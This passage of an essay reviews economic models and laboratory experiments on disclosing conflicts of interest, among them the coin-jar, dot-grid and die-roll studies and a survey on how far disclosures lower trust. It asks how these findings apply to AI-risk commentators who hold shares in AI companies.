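Readers who hear only one expert make smaller errors overall, but the expert still shifts their actions in the direction the expert wants. In the example with a gap of 0.3, the expert who wants more caution gets the reader to act at about 0.60 on average, when the right average is 0.50.

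### When disclosure helps

Both models assume a reader who has thought hard about the expert's motives, but many readers haven't. *An offer you can refuse* (Kartal and Tremewan, 2018) describes Inderst and Ottaviani's model of financial advice, in which disclosure helps naive clients because learning about a commission makes them wary.

Wariness does not always make readers more accurate, however. Suppose naive readers believe any number they hear, and the expert reports the truth plus the full gap, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.5, their expected squared error is 0.167, and disclosure that turned them into the wary readers of Crawford and Sobel's model would halve it. But with a gap of 0.1, their error is only 0.009, less than a third of the wary readers' 0.031. A slightly inflated number is still close to the truth, while wary readers learn only whether the true value is "low" or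 "high". In this model, naive readers gain from becoming wary only if the gap is larger than about a third.

The case for disclosure is much stronger when readers can verify what the speaker shows them. In this second family of models, a speaker can withhold information but can't lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the models to papers that Grossman and Milgrom published in 1981.

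Suppose a company has a verifiable safety score between 0 and 10 for its newest model, and readers know that it wants them to think the score is high. If readers treated silence as a sign of an average score, 5, every company with a score above 5 would publish. Readers would then take silence to mean a score between 0 and 5, or 2.5 on average, so companies above 2.5 would publish too. The average score among the silent companies would fall again, and this process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only a company with a score of 0 had no reason to publish.

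Unravelling depends on readers knowing what the speaker wants. If a silent speaker might equally be a critic withholding a good score, readers have no reason to treat silence as a sign of a bad score, and unravelling doesn't start. It also depends on readers being sure the speaker has a score to publish. If they think there is a 90% chance that the company ran the test, it can hide any score below about 2.4. If they think the chance is 50%, the cutoff rises to about 4.1.

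In the preliminary paper *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, Li and Liu (2022) combined these two kinds of uncertainty. Their expert knows the truth only with probability *q*, can withhold it but not misstate it, and wants an action either above or below it by *b*. If the reader doesn't know which way the expert leans, silence is roughly neutral and the reader chooses an action of 0.5. If the reader knows that the expert wants a high action, silence suggests that the truth is low, so the reader chooses an action below 0.5.

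This suspicion makes it harder for an informed expert to hide bad news, but it also misleads the reader when the expert is silent because they don't know the answer. Li and Liu found that disclosure helps if the gap is large or the expert is likely to be informed, and hurts if both are low. With *q* at 50% and the two directions equally likely, the break-even gap is about 0.23, and with *q* at 90% it is about 0.17. If the expert always knows the truth, disclosure always helps.

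Calculations from Li and Liu's formulas show that the possible harm and benefit of disclosure can differ greatly in size. With *q* at 50% and a gap of 0.2, disclosure raises the reader's error from 0.052 to 0.056. With *q* at 90% and a gap of 0.25, it lowers the error from 0.046 to 0.019. The harm is also less robust, because when Li and Liu made middling truths more likely than extreme ones, disclosure could help even at gaps where it had previously hurt. But they also cite evidence that real clients don't infer enough from silence, which would weaken unravelling and therefore the case for disclosure.

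Experts in this model prefer not to disclose their interests, so they would never do so voluntarily. Carlsmith did volunteer his, perhaps because he valued something the model leaves out, such as a reputation for candour.

Disclosure can also help when the speaker can refuse the incentive. In Kartal and Tremewan's model, an adviser who knows which of two policies is right can take a side payment that commits them to recommending a particular one. When the decision maker can see whether the adviser took the money, there are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, every adviser takes it and the advice is worthless, just as it would be without transparency. In the other, decision makers distrust anyone who took the money, so advisers refuse it and tell the truth. In this model, transparency therefore never hurts, and it helps if people settle on the second equilibrium.

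Kartal and Tremewan tested this in an experiment and found that mandatory transparency improved decisions. But most decision makers did not distrust paid advisers, and the improvement shrank as advisers learned this. The honest equilibrium requires readers to distrust paid advisers enough that taking the money isn't worthwhile. The Anthropic employee who considered irrevocably giving away all their equity was reasoning similarly.

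### Honest speakers under suspicion

Speakers who expect to be heard again have a reputation to protect. In a 1985 model by Sobel, which Chung and Harbaugh summarise in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, listeners discount a recommendation according to how much the expert gains by pushing it, relative to what the expert would lose from a damaged reputation. Disclosure could help listeners know which kind of mistake to look for in the expert's record. But Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, argue that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

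Concern for reputation can also distort the advice of people with no interest to hide. In a 2001 model by the economist Stephen Morris, an unbiased expert avoids recommending what a biased expert would recommend, so as not to look biased. Chung and Harbaugh showed that this can happen even in a single meeting.

In their game, a consultant recommends project A or project B to a client, who can reject both and take an alternative of their own. One project is worth $10 to the client and the other is worth nothing, and only the consultant knows which. The consultant earns nothing if the client takes the alternative. Some consultants earn $8 for either project, and others earn $10 for A and $5 for B.

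Suppose clients think the two kinds of consultant are equally common. If those who earn more for A always recommend it and the rest are honest, a recommendation of A is right two times in three, while a recommendation of B is always right. Clients will therefore accept B more readily. A consultant who earns the same for either project now does better by recommending B, even when A is better. Once some of these consultants do this, fewer of the remaining recommendations of A are honest, so clients trust them even less and the temptation to recommend B grows. If nobody minded lying, this would continue until recommendations carried no information.

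Chung and Harbaugh ran the game with 80 business students in four sessions. The table shows results from the last five of ten rounds under each condition. The first two columns of figures show how often consultants recommended a project when the other was better.

| Consultant's pay | Wrongly recommended A | Wrongly recommended B | Clients accepted A | Clients accepted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, and the client knows | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
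| More for A, and the client knows | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| More for A, client unsure | 56% | 19% | 52% | 72% |
| Equal, client unsure | 13% | 51% | 52% | 72% |

The acceptance rates in the last two rows are the same because clients couldn't tell the two kinds of consultant apart.

As predicted, consultants with equal pay tended to avoid recommending A, the suspicious project. When A was better, they recommended B 51% of the time if the client was unsure about their pay, but only 10% of the time if the client knew their pay. They did not do this at first and seem to have learned it over the ten rounds.

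If each project is better half the time, these rates mean that an average of 81% of recommendations were right across the two disclosed conditions, compared with 65% when clients were unsure. Much of this improvement came from consultants who had no conflict of interest.

Clients used the information less well. When they knew that the consultant earned more for A, they accepted recommendations of A 45% of the time, although accepting 68% of the time would have earned them more on average. Some of that caution may reflect a dislike of risk. When they were unsure of the consultant's incentives, they accepted recommendations of B 72% of the time, slightly more than the 66% that the recommendations' reliability justified. They don't seem to have realised that honest consultants had a reason to steer them towards B.

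The evidence is fairly thin. Chung and Harbaugh had only four observations because they counted each session as one. They also ran the conditions in the same order every time. Consultants who earned more for A lied more often when clients were unsure, but by then they had also had more practice. The lean towards B is harder to explain by practice, because consultants in the earlier rounds were paid equally and had no reason to lie.

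This result is consistent with Li and Madarász's. In the worked example from their setting, the reader suspects the expert of leaning in one of two opposite directions, and the suspicions partly cancel out. In Chung and Harbaugh's game, the reader suspects bias in only one direction, and honest consultants shift their advice away from it.

### Which assumptions fit arguments about AI

Every model above assumes that someone knows, or might know, the truth. Nobody knows the probability that AI will destroy humanity's future, so the models fit better on narrower questions, such as what an unpublished test found, where someone inside the company knows the answer.

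Readers of AI arguments also hear from many speakers. Wolitzky shows that a reader can sometimes get the whole truth from two experts who both know it, by responding to any disagreement with an action that both dislike. This would work badly for AI risk, because honest experts often disagree, and the reader would be punishing them for their honesty. Opposed interests are more useful when claims can be verified. A company may hide an alarming test result and a critic may hide a reassuring one, but if both have access to the same tests, each has a reason to publish what the other would leave out.

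Even a speaker with a large stake can make credible comparisons. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller wants to sell either of two goods and doesn't care which. Praise for both would be worthless, but a buyer can believe the seller about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an employee with equity may be a good guide to which of two AI dangers is worse, provided that both would affect the shares equally, even if they are unreliable about how dangerous AI is overall.

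Many claims about AI are partly checkable, so the models of verifiable evidence apply to some premises and the models of cheap talk to others. A company could publish its test transcripts, and readers who know its interests may reasonably treat silence as a bad sign. But silence can have innocent explanations, such as a confidentiality agreement, so a company can withhold bad results with less suspicion. If Li and Liu are right, disclosure should be most valuable from insiders, who are likely to know the facts and have a lot at stake. It may do slight harm when it comes from an outside commentator who owns a few shares and has no private information.

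Reputation restrains speakers only if someone eventually finds out whether they were right. Suppose a speaker gains 1 today by exaggerating a claim and would lose 5 if their reputation were ruined. Readers have a 50% chance of catching the exaggeration once the outcome is known, and the speaker discounts future losses by 10% a year. If the outcome is known after one year, the expected loss is about 2.3, so the speaker stays honest. If it takes ten years, the expected loss is just under 1, so the speaker gains by exaggerating. If the claim is never settled, the expected loss is zero. Reputation therefore discourages exaggeration more in forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do next year than in forecasts of extinction. Even when a forecast will soon be checked, a speaker who wants to look well informed may stay close to what the audience already believes.

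The models differ most from the AI debate in assuming that disclosure tells the reader which way the speaker leans and how far. Someone who declares Anthropic shares reveals neither, since talk of danger might raise or lower their value. In the example with a gap of 0.3, suppose the declaration leaves readers 80% sure that the speaker wants more caution. Their expected error would be about 0.063, slightly worse than the 0.058 they would have if the two directions seemed equally likely, but well below the 0.083 they would have if they were certain. A vague declaration therefore does less damage to cheap talk than an exact one, but it also does less to make a company's silence suspicious.

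Chung and Harbaugh's prediction applies even when no one has declared an interest, as long as the audience suspects one. If an audience suspects researchers of working for the AI industry, a researcher with no stake in any AI company may overstate the danger to show independence. If the audience instead suspects everyone of doom-mongering, the same researcher may understate it. A believable statement that the researcher has no such interest would remove the reason to do either.

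## Experiments on advisers who must disclose

The speakers in these models respond to disclosure by predicting how their audience will interpret it. Real advisers may also feel guilty about misleading someone, and less guilty once they have given a warning. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment on how advisers behave when they must disclose, which later researchers have repeatedly copied and disputed. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the detailed figures.

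### Coins in a jar

The 147 participants, all undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, were either advisers or estimators throughout. In each of six rounds, an adviser examined a jar of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed what it was worth. Only advisers knew that every jar held between $10 and $30. The jars were worth $18.16 on average. The experimenter shuffled the suggestions each round so that estimators couldn't get to know a particular adviser.

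Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. Some advisers earned the same amount as their estimator, and a note told estimators so. The other advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the guess was above the true value, from $1 for a guess 50 cents too high up to $5.50 for one more than $5 too high. Some of their estimators did not know this. The rest read in large bold type, directly under the adviser's suggestion, that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimator guessed.

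Advisers also wrote down their own best estimate of each jar and earned up to $2 if it was accurate. Cain and colleagues could therefore compare what advisers said with what they believed.

| Average per round | Shared interest, disclosed | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of advisers / estimators | 24 / 27 | 22 / 26 | 21 / 27 |
| Adviser's own estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
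| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers suggested values $3.32 above their own estimates when their conflict of interest was undisclosed and $7.10 above when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough. Disclosure raised suggestions by $4.00 and estimators' guesses by $1.33, so estimators removed about two-thirds of the extra exaggeration.

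The increase in estimators' errors is unlikely to be due to chance. The changes in earnings are less certain. If disclosure had no effect, differences that large would still occur about 5% of the time for estimators and 7% for advisers.

The estimators who knew about the conflict guessed $18.14 on average, which was almost exactly right. People tend to underestimate how much money is in a jar, so the exaggerated advice pushed their guesses towards the truth. But their guesses varied more, probably because some estimators discounted the advice heavily and others hardly at all, and this made their errors larger. Cain also recalculated the results as if each jar were worth what the unconflicted advisers thought. On that basis, disclosure cut estimators' earnings from $1.89 to $1.42. This difference is clearer, but the estimators were trying to guess the jars' actual value.

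### House prices

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, followed this up with a task that people find easier to judge. According to Cain's dissertation, 261 people took part, and estimators guessed the sale prices of four houses near the campus from a photograph, a map and basic details. Advisers also had tax valuations and the prices of comparable houses. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers who had to disclose wrote out the statement by hand.

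Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested prices about $31,000 above their own estimates without disclosure and about $52,000 above them with it. Estimators discounted the advice significantly more when the conflict was disclosed, but their average guess still rose by about $8,400, which could be due to chance. Their earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house, a drop that is probably not due to chance.

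In 2019 Sunita Sah repeated this study, in the only replication on record of Cain and colleagues' 2011 paper. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose. Sah found little or no effect on advisees' estimates, their accuracy or how much they discounted the advice, but when she pooled her results with the original ones, advisees earned less with disclosure. The evidence that disclosure can make speakers less accurate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes their audience less accurate.

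Anchoring may explain why estimators discount too little. In an experiment described in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. Before answering, they saw a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The warnings made no detectable difference, and answers stayed close to the suggested figures.

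People put less weight on conflicted advice when Cain and colleagues also gave them advice from someone with no conflict. But Loewenstein and colleagues report that the second adviser seemed to help only when people knew which adviser had a conflict, knew that the other did not, saw advice that was clearly biased, and got both pieces of advice at once.

### Why advisers exaggerate more

Cain and colleagues proposed two explanations. Advisers who expect people to discount their advice may exaggerate it to compensate (strategic exaggeration). They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning (moral licensing). The 2011 paper includes a study of each.

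In the study of strategic exaggeration, more advisers responded to disclosure by exaggerating further than by holding back. Those who held back expected advisees to dismiss advice that was too obviously inflated. In the study of moral licensing, participants considered it less unethical to give deliberately misleading advice if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first. Loewenstein and colleagues call this strong evidence, but it concerns moral judgements, so it can't show how much of the extra $4.00 in the coin study came from moral licensing.

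Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that strategic exaggeration may not make much logical sense, because advisers with no scruples should already exaggerate as much as they can, whether or not their interest is disclosed. In the coin study, however, the pay scheme gave even unscrupulous advisers a reason to exaggerate more after disclosure. Their pay stopped rising once the estimator's guess was more than $5 too high. An adviser who expected the estimator to subtract $4 from the suggestion therefore had to suggest $4 more than one who expected to be believed.

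### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

The estimators in these studies lost money because they discounted the advice too little. In *The burden of disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people may also follow advice they have come to distrust.

Loewenstein and colleagues describe one of the experiments, in which a chooser picked between two rolls of a die, each with its own list of prizes. The prizes for roll A were worth more than twice as much on average, and about 92% of people in a pilot preferred it. But conflicted advisers got a roll of their own only if the chooser picked B. Among choosers whose conflicted adviser recommended B, 52% picked B when they didn't know about the conflict and 81% did when the adviser had disclosed it. Those who knew trusted the advice less and were less happy with their choice, but felt more pressure to help the adviser.

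This pressure probably has two sources. A disclosed interest can sound like a request for a favour, and advisees may worry that refusing will suggest they think the adviser is corrupt. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019) studied this second worry in four experiments in *Insinuation Anxiety*.

In one experiment, 785 people imagined being a patient and listened to a doctor recommend a procedure. When the doctor disclosed that he would profit from it, average trust fell from 3.91 to 3.41 on a five-point scale, and worry about seeming to call him biased rose from 2.28 to 2.73. Despite that worry, participants said they were less likely to follow his advice. In all three experiments with imaginary doctors, disclosure either reduced people's stated willingness to follow the advice or left it about the same.

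The fourth experiment, with real choices, had the opposite result. A man presented as a professional interviewer offered ferry passengers $5 to fill in a short survey. They could then take the cash or enter a lottery worth $4.72 on average. When he gave no advice, 8% chose the lottery, compared with 20% when he recommended it and 42% when he also said he would get a small bonus if they chose it. When he recommended it and mentioned that it carried some risk, instead of mentioning a bonus, 17% chose it, so the effect did not come from talking for longer.

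Choosing the lottery was a small favour, costing passengers an average of 28 cents. They may simply have wanted to help him, and *Insinuation Anxiety* acknowledges that both kinds of pressure could have influenced them. People may be less willing to do a favour that costs them thousands of dollars.

Three changes reduced the pressure in the die-roll studies:

- Someone other than the adviser told the chooser about the conflict, without the adviser's knowledge.
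- The chooser decided in private.
- The chooser had time to think before deciding.

The pattern was similar with the imaginary doctors. Patients who learned of the conflict from a notice the receptionist gave them worried somewhat less about offending the doctor than those who heard it from him, and were less willing to follow his advice. It made little difference whether the law required the doctor to disclose.

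### Advisers who can refuse the conflict

In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let some advisers turn down the incentive to mislead, an option none of the advisers discussed so far had.

The experiments used a grid of 900 dots, some filled in and some clear. Advisers knew exactly how many were filled. Advisees saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if they guessed the number of filled dots in the full grid to within 10. In the first experiment, all 97 advisers had a conflict of interest, because they earned $5 if the advisee guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. Disclosure backfired, as it had with the coins.

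In the other two experiments, advisers could choose to earn either $5 if the advisee was accurate or $10 if the advisee guessed at least 100 too high. Some knew before choosing that they would have to disclose their choice. The second experiment had 101 advisers from the Pittsburgh area. The third had 248 university alumni, and one group could decide whether to disclose.

| Experiment | Disclosure | Advisers with a conflict | Average advice above the truth | Advisees within 10 dots |
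|---|---|---|---|---|
| No choice of pay | None | 100% | 29 dots | 28% |
| No choice of pay | Mandatory | 100% | 92 dots | 13% |
| Choice, Pittsburgh | None | 63% | 62 dots | 14% |
| Choice, Pittsburgh | Mandatory | 33% | 8 dots | 35% |
| Choice, alumni | None | 39% | 57 dots | 30% |
| Choice, alumni | Mandatory | 16% | 23 dots | 51% |
| Choice, alumni | Voluntary | 24% | 32 dots | 52% |

When advisers could refuse the conflict, disclosure made both them and their advisees more accurate, mainly because fewer advisers had a conflict. Alumni who accepted the conflict exaggerated by about 145 dots on average, whether or not they had to disclose it. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that moral licensing may not arise when people have chosen the conflict themselves. The evidence for this is thin, because only 17 Pittsburgh advisers and 14 alumni accepted a conflict that they had to disclose, and people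 willing to do that may be unusual.

It's also unclear how far conscience explains the refusals. In the Pittsburgh experiment, 74% of the advisers who refused the conflict gave an ethical reason, and they earned less than those who accepted it ($1.79 on average, against $3.33). But among alumni who could choose whether to disclose, those who refused the conflict earned more ($3.15, against $2.00). The difference may be due to chance, but refusing didn't clearly cost them money, because advisees trusted advisers who said they had no conflict.

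All 65 alumni in the voluntary group who refused the conflict told their advisees so. Of the 20 who accepted it, 11 disclosed it, although in Li and Liu's model experts never volunteer their interests. Most of the 11 gave an ethical reason, such as that advisees had a right to know. Advisees also learned when an adviser had declined to disclose, which made silence conspicuous. People usually don't notice when a commentator on AI says nothing about their shareholdings.

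Outside the laboratory, disclosure seems to discourage small conflicts of interest more than large ones. Sah and Loewenstein note that after the District of Columbia adopted a disclosure rule for drug marketing, companies spent less on marketing, including gifts to doctors. Sah and Loewenstein could not tell whether the doctors or the companies had pulled back. But Deck and Tracy cite research finding that a 2012 federal law on disclosing drug companies' payments to doctors had little effect on the average payment, and that companies ended up paying more to fewer doctors. In states that published such payments, the amounts fell for doctors who had been taking less than $100 and rose for those who had been taking more.

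### Reputation, penalties and professional norms

Advisers might also give less biased advice if bias lost them future clients. Deck and Tracy tested this in an experiment with 72 participants. Each client chose an adviser, read that adviser's estimates for two jars of coins, picked a jar, and received its value. Advisers earned 75 cents for each client who chose them and another 50 cents if the client picked jar A. Clients rated their adviser from one to five stars, and later clients saw the average rating. One extra star raised an adviser's chance of being chosen by about 32 percentage points.

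Without disclosure, advisers gave a jar about the same value whether or not it would earn them the bonus. When clients knew about the bonus, advisers valued the same jar about 52 cents higher if it was jar A, the one that earned it. Clients didn't correct for this, and for any given pair of estimates, disclosure made them about 12 percentage points more likely to pick jar A. Reputation had kept advisers honest, but once the bonus was disclosed, they seemed to feel free to inflate their estimates.

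The extra bias was small relative to the jars' value of about $18, and only marginally significant in some of the analyses. Deck and Tracy also point out that the conflict of interest was weak, because advisers earned most of their money from being chosen, and that clients got a rough indication of what the other jar was worth. Reputation might restrain advisers less if they had a larger conflict or less informed clients.

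Other researchers have found that disclosure can reduce bias in some conditions. Koch and Schmidt (2009) found that it did so when advisees received feedback and advisers had reputations. In an experiment by Church and Kuang (2009), investors could pay to have a biased adviser penalised. Disclosure combined with this threat sharply reduced advisers' bias and left investors better off.

*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure reminds advisers of what people in their position should do. It therefore reduces bias when advisers think the norm is to put clients first, and increases bias when they think the norm is to look after themselves.

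Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these favourable results depend on unrealistically obvious lies. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a very narrow range for the true value, and feedback often revealed that an adviser had gone outside it. In Church and Kuang's experiment, as they acknowledged, an adviser who gave bad advice was certain to be penalised if the investor asked for a penalty. In some of Sah's designs, the medical advisers knew that they were recommending the worse option, while the financial advisers could plausibly deny it. When Sah removed this difference, Cain and Banker say, her results showed only that disclosure reduces deliberate lying where medical norms apply. But a doctor who has taken a drug company's money may honestly believe that the company's drug is best.

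If Cain and Banker are right, disclosure should backfire when advisers can plausibly deny bias, and help when they can't. The next table applies this prediction to the experiments on numerical advice.

| Study | What the adviser knew | Could others catch a lie? | Advice with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin jars | A range $20 wide | Hardly | More biased |
| House prices | Prices of similar houses | Partly, in later rounds | More biased |
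| Deck and Tracy | A photograph of each jar | Partly | More biased |
| Dots, conflict unavoidable | The exact number | Not in time to matter | More biased |
| Koch and Schmidt | A very narrow range | Yes | Less biased |
| Church and Kuang | A range outside which advice was wrong | Yes, with a penalty | Less biased |
| Dots, conflict avoidable | The exact number | Not in time to matter | Less biased |

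Most of the table supports them, but the two dot experiments do not. In both, advisers knew the exact number, so anyone who gave an inflated figure knew it was false. Disclosure still backfired when the conflict was unavoidable. Whether someone can catch a lie in time to respond seems to matter more than whether advisers know they are lying. But when advisers could avoid the conflict, disclosure helped even though nobody could catch a lie. Cain and Banker don't discuss that result.

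Their objection also applies to the studies in which disclosure backfired. In the coin study, advisers with a disclosed conflict deliberately exaggerated, suggesting values $7.10 above what they believed, though nobody could have proved it. In the study of moral licensing, participants judged an adviser who intentionally gave a number outside the range known to contain the right one. Cain and Banker concede that their side has sometimes studied intentional bias too. They think most bias outside the laboratory is unintentional, but neither set of experiments tests whether disclosing a conflict reduces or increases unintentional bias.

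### Which findings apply to arguments about AI risk

An AI company employee who describes an unpublished safety test is in much the same position as the coin-jar advisers. If the employee is willing to slant the description, declaring equity in the company could make it less accurate. Deck and Tracy's results suggest that concern for reputation may not prevent this. If Sah is right, strong norms of honesty among researchers might prevent it.

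A forecaster who owns shares and sincerely believes that the chance of catastrophe is 2% isn't exaggerating, even if the shares have influenced that belief, so disclosure has no deliberate exaggeration to increase. The closest evidence on sincere beliefs is the advisers' own estimates, which they had a financial reason to get right. In the coin study, conflicted advisers valued the jars over $1 higher than unconflicted ones did. This might mean that they had started to believe their own exaggerated advice, but it could easily be chance, and the house-price study found no such difference. Disclosure changed the conflicted advisers' average estimate of a jar by only 16 cents. These studies therefore give no good reason to think that declaring an interest makes a sincere belief either more or less accurate.

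Even an honest forecaster may lose some of their audience by declaring an interest. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, found in six experiments that people were more inclined to switch advisers after hearing about a conflict of interest, even when they could see that the advice was good. But Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, describes cases where disclosure increases trust because it makes the speaker seem more expert. For example, someone who declares Anthropic shares may also be telling readers that they have worked there.

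Strategic exaggeration may also be harder in the AI debate than in these experiments. Advisers in the coin study could expect a warned estimator to adjust downwards. A commentator who declares shares in an AI company may not know which way readers will adjust, and without knowing that, can't exaggerate to offset the adjustment.

The pressure to comply probably affects readers less. Someone reading an essay at home can reject its argument in private and take as long as they like, and the die-roll studies found that two of the conditions that reduced the pressure were privacy and time. A legislator who meets the head of an AI company in person may find it harder to suggest that the company's warnings are self-serving.

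The results on avoidable conflicts apply best to people deciding whether to take equity or a consulting fee. Advisers in the dot experiments gave up a few dollars at most, while an early employee's shares may be worth far more. Carlsmith disclosed his equity and kept it, at least for now. Forecasters whose reputations depend on a prediction they have already published can't avoid the conflict.

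## Experiments on readers who are told of an interest

When advisers in laboratory experiments disclosed a conflict of interest, both their advice and people's response to it changed. To isolate the effect on readers, researchers have to keep the claim the same and vary only what readers learn about the person making it. Barrios and colleagues, whose formula for the reliability of a conflicted finding appeared earlier, ran such an experiment with about 2,500 people.

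### What a disclosure costs in trust

The participants came from three groups. The 469 "selected" economists belonged to leading research networks or a University of Chicago expert panel. The 777 "ordinary" economists came from a much longer list of academics. The 1,280 members of the public came from a sample the polling company YouGov had matched to the US adult population. These figures exclude people who failed an attention check.

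Each participant read nine short scenarios in random order. Most began with a finding from an article in a reputable journal, such as that the benefits of ride-sharing outweigh its costs, and participants said how much they believed it. They then read a disclosure about the author, the funding or the data, and rated on a seven-point scale how it changed their trust. The details varied at random, so that some participants read, for example, that an author had received $10,000 and others $1 million.

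Barrios and colleagues converted the answers into percentages, counting "somewhat undermines my trust" as a 20% fall, "seriously undermines" as 50% and complete distrust as 100%. The first two values are a matter of judgement. When they had the language model GPT-4o assign values instead, it gave 50% and 75%. Comparisons between conflicts are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

On this scale, disclosing a conflict of interest lowered trust by 28% on average. In the seven scenarios about economics, trust fell by 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among selected ones. In the other two scenarios, about an Alzheimer's drug and a safety test after an industrial accident, it fell by 42% to 44% in every group.

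The size of the payment made only a modest difference. An author who had taken a $10,000 consulting fee from a trading firm lost 37% of readers' trust, and one who had taken $1 million lost 44%. Barrios and colleagues think this fits a suspicion that money biases researchers' judgement better than a suspicion that researchers sell their results, since a larger payment should then buy more distortion. Mentioning a payment at all may matter more than its size. An author who had been an expert witness for the US Department of Justice lost 8% of readers' trust when the disclosure omitted the pay, and 21% when it gave a figure of $400,000. Commenters pressed Carlsmith to say how much he earned, but these results suggest that giving a figure might have reduced readers' trust in him without telling them much more about his reliability.

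The largest fall in trust in the survey, 52%, came when participants learned that a credit-card company could review a paper and control which findings became public. The company had supplied the data for the study, which found its business practices efficient. When participants learned that the company had waived that right, trust rose by 12% (17% in a later passage of the same paper). Economists accounted for nearly all of the rise, and the public's 3% increase could easily be due to chance. Typical declarations leave out who controls publication, although Carlsmith's included it.

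The survey may overstate all these effects. Participants knew from the start that it was about conflicts of interest, and they had to answer directly whether each disclosure changed their minds, which may have prompted them to say it did. Barrios and colleagues found no significant difference between answers to early and late scenarios, but this can't rule out such a bias, because everyone knew the survey's purpose before the first scenario. Only 18% of the selected economists and 8% of the ordinary ones responded, and those who did may care more than most about conflicts. On the science scenarios, though, the economists' answers matched the public's.

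### Leniency towards one's own field

Conflicts of interest reduced economists' trust less when the study was in their own specialty. When the trading study's author had taken a $1 million consulting fee, trust fell by 15% among financial economists and by 36% among economists who study competition between firms. In a scenario about supermarket mergers, where the author had earned $400,000 as an expert witness for a private company, trust fell by 39% among financial economists and by 23% among competition economists.

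Barrios and coauthors conclude that researchers underestimate bias among their close colleagues, perhaps because admitting it would mean admitting their own. Specialists do not seem to have already allowed for how common such conflicts are in their field, since they would then have trusted the findings less to begin with, and they trusted them at least as much as other economists did.

Only about 70 competition economists took part, split across six versions of the trading scenario, so the 36% probably comes from about a dozen of them. The reversal in the second scenario makes the pattern harder to dismiss as chance. If AI researchers behave in the same way, they will discount a colleague's arguments less than outsiders do when the colleague owns shares in an AI company. The survey can't show which group's discount would be closer to the right one.

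### Reputation and politics

Two scenarios tested how non-financial interests affect trust. In one, participants read a finding about whether higher income taxes help economic growth, then learned that the author had written a book arguing that they do. Economists lowered their trust by 5% if the finding agreed with the book and raised it by 4% if it didn't. Members of the public lowered theirs by 19% in both cases.

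The public's response is hard to justify. An author whose new finding contradicts their own book has made something close to a statement against interest, which deserves about as much trust as the same finding from a neutral researcher. The ride-sharing scenario produced a similar result across all groups. When a ride-sharing company had supplied the data, trust fell by 27% if the finding favoured the industry and by 13% if the finding went against it. Participants may have suspected the company's data for other reasons, such as errors that nobody outside the company could check. Still, if a forecaster who once predicted that AI would arrive late now warns that it is close, declaring the old forecast may lower the public's trust in the new one.

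In the other scenario, a study had found either that access to abortion raises women's lifetime earnings or that it has no effect. Participants then learned that the author belonged to the Democratic or the Republican Party and was a large donor to it.

| Author | Finding | Fall in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | No effect on earnings | 32% |
| Democrat | Higher earnings | 19% |
| Democrat | No effect on earnings | 13% |
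| Republican | Higher earnings | About zero |

Trust fell by 17% on average, and by more when the finding suited the author's party. Readers' own politics also mattered. Among selected economists, a Republican author who found higher earnings gained trust from everyone, especially readers at the two political extremes. A Democrat with the same finding lost trust from everyone, especially very conservative readers, and conservative readers also trusted Democrats slightly less when they found no effect. Barrios and colleagues infer that Republicans distrust Democrats whatever they find, while Democrats believe results they like even when the author has a conflict. The evidence for the first claim is thin among these economists, because only 2% said they had voted for Donald Trump in 2020.

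Political labels of this kind also occur in the AI debate. An author who declares support for a pause in AI development, or for faster progress, tells readers both which conclusion to be suspicious of and which side the author is on. The abortion results suggest that some readers will respond to the author's side regardless of the argument.

### From lost trust to lost value

Readers knew before seeing the disclosure that the author might have a conflict of interest, so they already trusted the paper less than they would have trusted one they knew had no conflict. The fall in trust after the disclosure therefore understates how much less they trust a conflicted paper than an unconflicted one.

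Suppose readers first give a finding a 70% chance of being true, and a disclosure lowers this by 28%, to about 50%. Suppose also that they expected 39% of papers to be conflicted. Their initial 70% was then an average of 50% for the conflicted papers and some higher figure, *p*, for the rest:

0.39 × 50% + 0.61 × *p* = 70%

This gives a *p* of about 83%. The conflicted paper's 50% is only 61% of that, so readers value it 39% less than an otherwise identical paper without a conflict. In general, if *r* is the fall in trust and *λ* is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted,

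discount = *r* / (1 − *λ*(1 − *r*))

If readers expected no conflicts, *λ* would be zero and the discount would equal the fall in trust. The more conflicts they expected, the more the fall in trust understates the discount.

Barrios and colleagues set *λ* at 39% because they found a potential conflict in 39% of the papers the *American Economic Review* published between 2019 and 2023. The discount is also 39%, but this is a coincidence. For particular types of conflict, they used the share of papers with that type.

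| Disclosure | Fall in trust | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Data provider may review the paper | 52% | 58% |
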